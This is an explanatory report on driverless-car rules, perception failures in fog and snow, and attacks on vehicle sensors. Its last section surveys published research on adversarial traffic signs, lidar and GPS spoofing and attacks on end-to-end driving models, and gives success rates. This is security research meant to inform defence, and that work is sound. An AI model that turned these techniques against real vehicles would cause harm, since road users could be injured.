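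A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the ADS throughout its life. Auditors examine the company as much as the car, checking, for instance, who can stop an unsafe software release and how reports of near misses reach the engineers. The manufacturer must also write a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

Test environments must be credible, since a simulator in which every pedestrian is easy to see would make a poor detector look good. In *ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulations, summarises an amendment from 10 June that would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations.

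The rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* require manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform on the road after sale and report the results. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data, which could help investigators determine whether the ADS was driving before a crash and how it responded.

Self-driving vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to apply this comparison if they explain their method.

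Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the regulatory texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). No single driving test earns a car approval, so the authority has to judge the manufacturer's whole safety argument, which requires more expertise than measuring a braking distance.

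### When and where the UN rules apply

Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth do so, it will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, which was wrong for this regulation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) puts the number of parties at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour.

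There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The table compares the texts with existing EU and US rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Where they apply | Who checks the ADS before sale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Parties to a 1958 treaty, including the EU and Japan, unless they opt out | An approval authority | Expected in force around 30 January 2027 |
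| GTR 26 | Parties to a 1998 treaty, including the US, Canada and China, if they adopt it in national law | Depends on national law | Established in June 2026, with no direct legal force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The EU | An approval authority | In force since September 2022, with later amendments |
| US federal standards | The US | The manufacturer | No standard specific to ADSs |

Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that obtains approval in one country can sell the same type of vehicle in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty has no such mutual recognition. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a country that votes for a GTR should start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law. If the country decides it cannot adopt the rules, it sends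 WP.29 a written explanation. The American vote in June therefore places no new duty on American manufacturers.

China is likely to move faster. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that China was basing a national regulation on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers may therefore face different requirements even in countries that voted for the same text.

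### European law

The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In its original form, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three uses: transport within a predefined area, journeys along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking in predefined facilities. A vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only when stationary, which avoids handing control back to a distracted driver at speed. Regulation 185 is broader because it also covers Level 3 systems that return control to the driver while the vehicle is moving.

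Like the ISO standards, the EU regulation distinguishes faults from limits in what the system can do. It defines "functional safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from causes such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers must consider ordinary traffic, rare critical situations and component failures. They must also have a safety management system and report data from vehicles in use.

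The EU and UN rules describe the human benchmark differently. The EU regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Read literally, this comparison includes tired and drunk drivers, so a system could meet this benchmark and still drive worse than a competent and careful driver.

Even after a fully automated vehicle is approved, the European Commission leaves member states free to regulate how it circulates in traffic and operates in local transport services. A company with an approved robotaxi could therefore still need permission to run a service in a particular city.

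The EU's AI Act of 2024 will affect carmakers mainly indirectly, through later changes to vehicle law. An AI safety component in a vehicle can be classified as high-risk under the Act, but most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to products under vehicle type-approval law. Instead, when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on such components, it must take into account the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

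### American self-certification

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. NHTSA can investigate later and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. States regulate the testing and operation of driverless cars on their roads.

The federal standards fit self-driving cars badly. Many of them assume hardware from the 1970s or 1980s, according to a January notice in the Federal Register (2026). A company that adds an ADS to an ordinary car can certify it without demonstrating to a federal authority that the software drives safely. But if the company removes the steering wheel and pedals, it may have trouble with standards that assume a human driver, however well the software drives. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) sought views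 on the agency's study of how 81 federal standards apply to vehicles with new designs, particularly those with an ADS.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible topics, and it plans to accept them until 31 July 2027. A summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including safety management, safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and interactions with emergency services. NHTSA plans to publish the draft chapters one at a time and then combine them. Several of the topics closely match those in the UN rules.

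This system lets companies change their software without waiting for approval, but it also makes the public depend heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement until a problem appears on the road. In January, NHTSA asked whether the draft GTR would conflict with federal standards or hinder innovation. The answers could influence whether the United States makes any of the draft binding.

### Do AI standards lag behind the technology?

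Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that they do. They found that automotive safety standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to AI's whole lifecycle, even though a model's behaviour depends on its data. They also point out that fine-tuning a pre-trained model changes its weights, so developers cannot rely on earlier proofs that it was safe. For the same reason, developers would have to test the truck network in the BSI example again as a sign detector in a different vehicle, whatever its record in trucks.

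Ullrich and colleagues published their survey in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. ISO/PAS 8800 has chapters on datasets and on monitoring after release, so it fills part of the gap they described. But it does not set thresholds for acceptable data or model performance, so developers have to justify their own.

End-to-end models expose another gap. In the BSI example, engineers can measure how often the software detects a stop sign because detection is a separate output, but an end-to-end model may have no such output. In October 2026 Japan proposed that UN experts first identify the issues these systems raise, then discuss whether the systems need specific requirements, and finally consider amendments. Japan's paper mentions that it is difficult to reproduce a model's behaviour and find the cause of an accident. Companies are already developing such systems, so the criticism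 still holds on this point.

Supporters of the UN approach reply that regulators should specify the result and let manufacturers choose the technology. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the rules as technology-neutral. In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also favoured performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A rule that specified a detector or test score could soon be obsolete, and manufacturers could tune their cars to a fixed test, as with the standard pedestrian dummies.

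The reply is a convincing argument against detailed design rules, but it makes the quality of the assessment crucial. In October 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Such gaps matter more under mutual recognition, because one authority's lenient decision can open the market in many countries. WP.29's experts have started work on a second phase of the rules, and a separate workshop on putting them into practice first met on 15 October.

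The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company manages AI, including its data, testing and model changes, so that authorities need not create special AI tests or reapprove a model after each update. Manufacturers could then correct dangerous weaknesses quickly. But an update that fixes stop sign detection in fog could worsen pedestrian detection, and a company with a sound management process might still not notice. The Joint Research Centre's advice on new tests after substantial changes would therefore still apply.

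## Why do perception systems fail in bad weather, new places and unfamiliar scenes?

Perception systems often fail in fog, in a new city or in front of a strange object because the sensor data no longer resemble the software's training data. Bad weather can also leave the sensors recording too little for any software to work with. More varied training data can help with unfamiliar scenes but cannot reveal a pedestrian whom snow has hidden from every sensor. In one 2026 test, simulated snow, rain and fog each cut a detector's score by roughly half or more. Combining several kinds of sensor helps as long as at least one still works well. Software that warns of missed objects still raises too many false alarms to be relied on to stop a car by itself.

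### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two main kinds. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. A detector trained on daytime images faces this shift at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labelled as pedestrians. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, for example when a new type of vehicle appears that the model has no label for.

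Moving a car to a new city can cause both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and exported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ.

An out-of-distribution input, which is unlike anything well represented in the training data, can still lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European road sign, which is inside the ODD of a car built for Europe even though the model may have seen too few images to learn it. A Chinese sign would be outside that ODD. The rare sign is harder for a driverless car to handle, because the car is on a permitted road in permitted weather and so has no reason to stop based on its ODD.

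### What happens to each sensor

The table shows typical effects. Their strength depends on the hardware and on how bad the conditions are.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur parts of the image | Fewer points return and the range shrinks | Small effect, except in severe rain |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets scatter the laser pulses | Small effect |
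| Snow | Flakes or slush cover the lens | Flakes create false points and hide real ones | Returns thin out in heavy snow |
| Low sun | Pixels saturate and lose detail | Sunlight adds noise | Almost no effect |
| New city | Signs, buildings and vehicles look different | Street shapes differ | Metal structures cause different stray echoes |
| Misalignment | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Points land in the wrong place | Echoes land in the wrong place |
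| Rare object | Its appearance matches no known class | Its shape matches no known class | It may reflect weakly |

Fog affects radar less than other sensors because radar waves, which are a few millimetres long, pass through small droplets much more easily than laser light does. But Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) report in *RAF* that both lidar and radar lose returns in severe weather, often leaving only a few points on an object.

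Misalignment can mislead the software even when every sensor works perfectly. If a camera turns by an angle θ relative to the lidar, an object at distance D appears to shift sideways by about

offset = D tan θ

If the lidar and camera are misaligned by 1 degree, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears shifted by half a metre, roughly the width of a person. At 3 degrees the shift is 1.6 metres, and the software may match the lidar points on the pedestrian with the camera's view of a parked van. A knock, constant vibration or a sensor upgrade can cause this misalignment. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, mostly from the car industry. They conclude that engineers must recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data whenever a sensor's specification changes, and that postponing this makes the system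 less reliable.

### How benchmarks measure the loss

Researchers measure robustness either by corrupting existing recordings or by making new ones in bad weather. Corruption benchmarks began with ImageNet-C, which uses ordinary photographs, and later extended to three-dimensional detection with Robo3D and RoboBEV (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, 2026).

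Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, corrupted part of nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. They applied 16 types of corruption, including fog, snow, misalignment and lost camera images, at three levels of severity. They then tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar. For each type of corruption i, the resilience score is

RS = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 × A_clean)

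where A₁ to A₃ are the detector's scores at the three severities and A_clean is its score on the original data. The underlying score combines average precision with errors in properties such as an object's position, size and speed.

Averaged over all the corruptions, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their clean scores. Is-Fusion had the best clean score, 74.0, and kept 62.1% of it, averaging about 46 on corrupted data. CMT scored slightly lower on clean data, at 72.9, but kept 67.2%, averaging about 49 on corrupted data. A developer who looked only at clean scores would therefore have chosen the less robust of these two.

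Scores also depend on how severe the test is. In fog, they were stable at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres. A careful human could still drive at 50 km/h in such fog, because the car would need only about 28 metres to stop on a dry road, including one second of reaction time.

A detector's average score can hide how poorly it works in the worst conditions. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-lidar detector called Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, a benchmark with 20 corruptions at five severities. Its score for detecting cars was 85.9 on clean data, 80.0 in strong sunlight, 45.1 in fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. The detector lost 60% of its clean score in snow, but only 14% on average across all 20 corruptions.

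Such losses are not inevitable. Thai and colleagues also list published scores for RoboFusion, which uses image features from a large general-purpose vision model. Its largest version scored above 85 in snow, rain and fog. Thai and colleagues treat these scores only as context because evaluation methods differ between papers. If the scores are comparable, though, the simulated weather left enough information in the data to find the cars, and Focals Conv-F failed mainly because the data was unfamiliar to it.

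Recording real weather avoids doubts about whether simulated weather is realistic, but it makes comparisons harder. Park and colleagues used K-Radar, which contains 58 sequences recorded in conditions from clear weather to heavy snow. L4DR, a lidar-radar detector, scored 76.8 in normal weather, 53.8 in heavy snow and 89.7 in fog. Fog is unlikely to improve detection, so the foggy recordings probably show easier scenes. Researchers can use simulated fog to compare the same street with and without it, provided that the simulation is realistic.

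### Why a low average error rate can be dangerous

Misses in different frames are not independent when they share a cause, such as a branch in front of a stop sign. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If those misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, which an engineer could reasonably ignore.

Now suppose that 1% of the frames come from dense fog. The detector misses the pedestrian in 90% of the foggy frames and 0.1% of the others, so its average miss rate is still about 1%:

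0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

But the chance of ten misses in a row is now

0.99 × 0.001¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035

or about one in 290. Almost all of this risk comes from the fog, where the detector misses the pedestrian throughout more than a third of ten-frame stretches. At ten frames per second, such a stretch lasts one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the misses within the fog as independent. In reality, the same thick patch may hide the pedestrian in frame after frame.

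In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the lidar points. A detector using lidar alone then missed an object and found it only five samples later, when the object was closer. The dataset has two samples per second, so the delay was about two and a half seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres. Tracking software would not help, because it needs a first detection.

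Hodge and colleagues warn that performing correctly 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. Developers also need to know the miss rate in each condition. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues suggest attaching a set of conditions to every performance requirement. For example, a detector 50 metres from a crossing might have to locate the pedestrians there correctly whether its lens is clean or scratched.

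### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on the conditions it handles badly. As in Hawkins's stop-sign example, developers look for gaps in the data, such as a lack of foggy nights, and fill them with new recordings, altered versions of existing recordings or synthetic images. Simulators can add fog and snow to real lidar scans. Hodge and colleagues also describe image generators that place unusual objects in a scene to help people see which kinds confuse a model.

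The number of combinations limits this approach. Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 causes of poor camera data, from scratches to an unstable power supply, and divide them into five groups. Combining the causes within each group gives 252 situations. Combining them across groups as well, such as a scratched lens at night, would give as many as 80 million. The researchers leave choosing the most critical situations to future work.

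Synthetic data may also differ from real data in ways that nobody notices. A detector could learn to recognise pedestrians in one program's artificial fog but miss them in real fog, and a test with the same program would not reveal the problem. Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving gradually from simulation to real driving and using the differences between the two to improve both the simulator and the driving system.

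### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness. BEVFusion, the detector that Kumar and colleagues tested, converts camera images and lidar points into separate overhead maps of the scene, then joins the maps and detects objects in the result.

Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images, using dirt patterns from real lenses, and randomly removed lidar points. They did not retrain the detector. The table shows its mean average precision, in per cent.

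| Sensors used | Clean data | Dirty camera | 90% of lidar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Combining camera and lidar data helped. With a dirty camera, the combined system's score fell by less than three points, and with most of the lidar data missing, adding the camera raised the score from 34.1 to 50.1. But removing lidar points at random imitates fog only crudely, because fog hides distant objects first and can also create false points. Kumar and colleagues also degraded only one sensor at a time, whereas a snowstorm affects both.

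Liu and colleagues found that losing either the camera images or many of the lidar points had little effect, but losing both reduced scores substantially. Redundant sensors, like redundant computers, protect a car only if the same problem does not disable them all.

Adding a sensor can make detection worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to two lidar-radar detectors and sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much the weather blocked the camera's view. The scores below measure how accurately each version located cars in a top-down view.

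| Detector and sensors | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

A camera with a fully blocked view lowered 3D-LRF's score by more than 13 points, because the detector kept using image data that no longer contained any information about the cars. Park and colleagues' remedy is a reliability map, which estimates for each part of the image how far the detector should trust it. The software multiplies the image features there by

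0.2 + 0.8R

where R is the estimated reliability, from 0 to 1. A completely unreliable area therefore keeps only a fifth of its influence. To train the map, the researchers labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked and taught the software to compare camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place. When they let the detector learn the weights without these labels, L4DR did worse than with no map at all.

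The map only brought both detectors back to about the score they had without a camera. When snow covers the lens and also thins the lidar and radar returns, ignoring the camera does not restore the missing points. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, 2026) found that fusion does not guarantee protection from deliberate manipulation either.

### Adapting an existing detector

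Developers can also adapt a trained detector to new conditions without rebuilding it. Thai and colleagues left their detector unchanged and inserted small networks that correct the data from each sensor before fusion. For the camera, the correction is

C′ = C + γR(C)

where C is the original set of image features, R is the small network and γ controls the strength of the correction. Since γ starts at zero, the adapted detector initially behaves exactly like the original. Training on corrupted data then adjusts γ and R.

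With corrections for both sensors, the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog, with no loss on clean data. These are large gains, but the score in snow was still 36% below the clean score. Thai and colleagues do not claim that the method can recover completely missing information. They tested only car detection on this benchmark, so the gains for pedestrians could be smaller.

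Their method finishes training the model before the car is on the road. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the model while it is in use. One technique, Tent, changes some of the model's settings to make its predictions more certain, but a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Fernández Llorca and Gómez's objection to cars that learn on the road also applies to test-time adaptation.

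### Estimating uncertainty

If a detector gave low confidence scores when it was likely to be wrong, the car could slow down in response. The scores must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. Developers choose T using a set of labelled images, and a value that works on clear days may be wrong in fog.

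Another method is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

Missed objects are a more basic problem, because the detector may not produce any confidence score for an object it misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify frames with missed objects from the detector's highest confidence score in each frame, but this worked worse than guessing. Frames with missed objects probably contained more objects overall, so at least one was more likely to get a high score.

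### Warning of unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

Out-of-distribution detection looks for unfamiliar inputs directly. A monitor gives each input x a score s(x), for example its distance from the most similar training examples, and issues a warning if

s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that engineers choose. Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, however. A car may drive safely past a building unlike any in its training data, and it may miss a half-hidden pedestrian on a perfectly ordinary street. Some researchers therefore train monitors to predict the detector's mistakes instead.

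Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared failure prediction with out-of-distribution detection on everyday photographs of people. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects an image if they differ too much. They set it to wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector missed nobody. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard methods of out-of-distribution detection raised the figure from 64.3% to only about 65%.

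The improvement comes from rejecting difficult images, which a moving car cannot simply skip. The monitor was also much less effective on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six such kinds, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted images. In bad weather alone, it found 71.4%.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested a similar idea on driving data. Their monitor, TRIM, summarises the internal activity of a lidar detector over four frames and estimates whether the detector has missed an object in the area ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. A false alarm is a warning on one of the other 5,101 frames, and a missed hazard is one of the 918 frames without a warning. The table converts the published rates into numbers of frames.

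| Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 24% | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 184 | 50% | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 92 | 64% | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 46 | 76% | 3,872 | 18% |
| 99% | 9 | At least 92% | At least 4,688 | At most 16% |

Lower thresholds appear further down the table. If every warning stopped the car, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the hazards would cause needless stops in three-quarters of the frames where no object was missed, and the car could hardly drive. A threshold high enough to catch only half the hazards would still cause many needless stops, and 459 hazards would pass without a warning.

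Using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate only slightly, from 82% to 76% at the setting that catches 95% of hazards. The researchers tested one detector on one dataset, and a better monitor may well be possible, but theirs is far from ready to control a car by itself.

### Using several layers

Supporters of these methods do not expect any one to be enough. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a lightweight extra signal to use alongside other evidence. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the data, the model, its components and the whole system, because a monitor at one level may miss problems at another.

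The benefit depends on how different the layers are. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of hazards and raise false alarms in 50% of safe frames. If their errors are independent and the car responds to a warning from either, it catches 96% of hazards, but its false-alarm rate rises to 75%. That is hardly better than TRIM alone with a lower threshold. If the car responds only when both give a warning, the false-alarm rate falls to 25%, but it catches only 64% of hazards. Two monitors that use the same lidar would probably do worse, because fog would tend to cause errors in both at once. A layer that uses different information, such as a visibility sensor or a weather report, is likely to add more.

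Layers are also more useful if a warning does not always have to stop the car. The car might only slow down for one doubtful signal but pull over for several together. Developers can also collect warnings from a whole fleet, where a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time but does not interrupt a journey. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to look for slow as well as sudden changes in the data, so that developers know when to retrain a model or revise its ODD. If the warnings show that the original assumptions no longer hold, Ullrich and colleagues advise improving the method or narrowing the conditions of use. For the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested, that could mean barring the car from fog with visibility below 150 metres until a better detector passes the test at 50 metres.

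## Can attackers make a self-driving car misread the road?

Attackers can make a car misread the road under the right conditions. Researchers have made production cars recognise traffic signs that did not exist, and have used lasers to hide an inflatable car from a software-driven vehicle, which then hit the inflatable. But an attack that fools one component often has no effect on how the car drives, because the car's map, memory, other sensors or planner may correct the error. Few if any such attacks have been recorded on public roads. The threat still deserves attention because an attack that works on one car may work on every car with the same software.

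### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered deliberately so that a model misreads it. Formally, for an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and ε limits the size of the change, for example to a few brightness levels per pixel. The attacker picks the most harmful change within this limit. Fog may change an image far more, but it is not tailored to the model's particular weaknesses.

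Tiny changes can add up because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of size 0.02, positive or negative, and adds up the results. By moving every value by 0.01 in the more harmful direction, an attacker can shift the total by

30,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 6

If the total is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a stop sign, a drop of 6 can reduce the model's confidence from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by less than 0.04. Neural networks are more complicated than this model, but many respond to small changes in a similar way.

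An attacker outside the car cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to change something in the street instead. The altered object must then keep fooling the model as the car approaches. Between 80 and 10 metres away, a sign becomes eight times as tall in the image, and the viewing angle and light may change too. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works on average:

maximise E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)]

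where t is a random change of distance, angle or light, and E is the average over many such changes. A pattern this sturdy is usually too large to be invisible, so the practical limit is how much area it covers or how suspicious it looks.

Attacks that work in simulation often work less well outdoors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage fooled three groups of image-recognition models in 66% to 73% of tests, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real surroundings.

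### What attackers can falsify

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. The table summarises the main kinds of attack on cars and adds false network messages, which their survey leaves out.

| Target | How the attack works | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, vehicles and road surfaces | A printed or projected pattern makes camera software miss, misclassify or misplace something | The view changes as the car moves |
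| Camera | A laser or other strong light distorts the image | Aiming; nearby objects are hard to hide |
| Lidar | Laser pulses imitate or drown out real returns, which creates or hides objects | Aiming; newer lidars vary their timing or check their pulses |
| Radar | False radio signals create, hide or move objects | The signal weakens with distance |
| Satellite positioning | Forged signals shift the car's estimated position | Limited precision; the car has other ways to find its position |
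| Network messages | A false report describes a hazard or road layout that does not exist | Checks on the sender and comparison with the car's own sensors |

Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams so that objects appear or vanish. In simulation, this caused Autoware, an open-source driving system, to make dangerous manoeuvres.

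False lidar returns can also mislead a car about its own position, because the software finds that position by matching lidar data to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested such attacks on three popular matching methods using real ground vehicles, and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in each, which is more than the width of a typical lane. These attacks often fail in cities, where the lidar has many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that succeeds there much more often.

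A digital signature on a warning sent over the network can show who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the warning is true. An attacker who controls one properly registered car could use it to report a crash that never happened. Other cars can check the report with their own sensors, but only once they are close enough to see the place.

Attackers could also tamper with training data before a car is on the road. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that this made sign-recognition models much less accurate.

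### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The altered signs misled the system consistently in real driving conditions. Most later studies tested academic models instead of the systems in cars on sale.

The first large-scale measurement on commercial systems followed in 2024. Some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over reliably to others. Overall success rates were much lower than researchers had expected from academic tests.

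One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember where they have seen a sign, so a later miss does not erase it. Suppose a system checks for a sign 20 times during an approach, and an attack hides the sign in 95% of the checks. If the errors were independent, the chance of hiding it every time would be only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. A pattern that passes for a sign in just 5% of checks would fool the system at least once with a probability of

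1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The real difference between attacks that hide signs and attacks that create them is probably smaller, because errors in successive images are not independent and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign. Still, a per-image success rate can overstate the danger of hiding signs and understate the danger of creating them.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that look to people like adverts or graffiti but that software reads as traffic signs. Someone could display one on a billboard or the back of a van. The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, and in 97% of tests on the recognition systems of two production cars. In a simulated full driving system, they caused a needless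 emergency stop every time, whereas earlier attacks never did.

These results are strong, but two car brands and two types of sign are a small sample, given how much the commercial systems differed in the larger measurement. Sign recognition in production cars also usually assists a driver, who can ignore a falsely detected stop sign. A driverless car has no driver to catch the error, though it may have a detailed map that shows no stop sign there.

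### From a fooled model to a dangerous manoeuvre

An attack on a detector matters only if it changes what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused a detector to fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the vehicle once the test included tracking, planning and control. But it also cites work in which patches on the road surface caused an automated lane-centring system to steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

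In the example of the parked vans, an attacker who hides the pedestrian from the camera for two frames achieves nothing, because the tracker continues to treat the pedestrian as present. The attack has to last longer, and Zhang and colleagues note that keeping up a false prediction for six frames is much harder than causing one in a single frame. The error also has to be close to the car's path to force a sudden response, and nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide. Even then, the lidar may detect what the camera has missed.

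Whether an attack works also depends on the driving software. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that other vehicles brake because they expect it to move. According to Zhang and colleagues, this would not work on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, because Apollo does not predict the movement of stationary objects. Apollo also includes a neural predictor that researchers have attacked, but uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

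But later stages can worsen an error as well as absorb it. Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into real driving recordings and ran the altered recordings through common detection, tracking and prediction software.

| Inserted error | Result |
|---|---|
| The detector labels a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second | The tracker discards the car's history, and the system stops predicting its movement |
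| Lidar data arrives one second late | The combined camera-lidar detector misses a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The car's estimated position is off by less than a metre | The system wrongly predicts that another vehicle will accelerate towards the car |

The tracker that keeps following the pedestrian when the detector briefly misses them can therefore lose a car when the detector briefly mislabels it. These experiments show how one error could lead to another, but they are not complete attacks, because nobody had to fool a real sensor and no vehicle was moving. The wider literature has a similar gap, since researchers had tested only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against systems that combine sensors.

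The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving models, which *Beyond Crash* (2026) attacked with patterns that influence steering. On a physical test platform, the steering consistently followed the pattern shown on a phone screen. In separate tests, patterns made for one group of models also worked on two others.

### A laser attack on a moving vehicle

The most realistic test of a lidar attack is in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). Sato and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away, and tried to hide a pedestrian from its lidar. Earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres.

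The table shows their results at 60 km/h for two lidars. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, which helps it recognise its own laser pulses, so the researchers used a different attack on it. The detection rates come from tests without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: normal detection | AT128: attack success | AT128: normal detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
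| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
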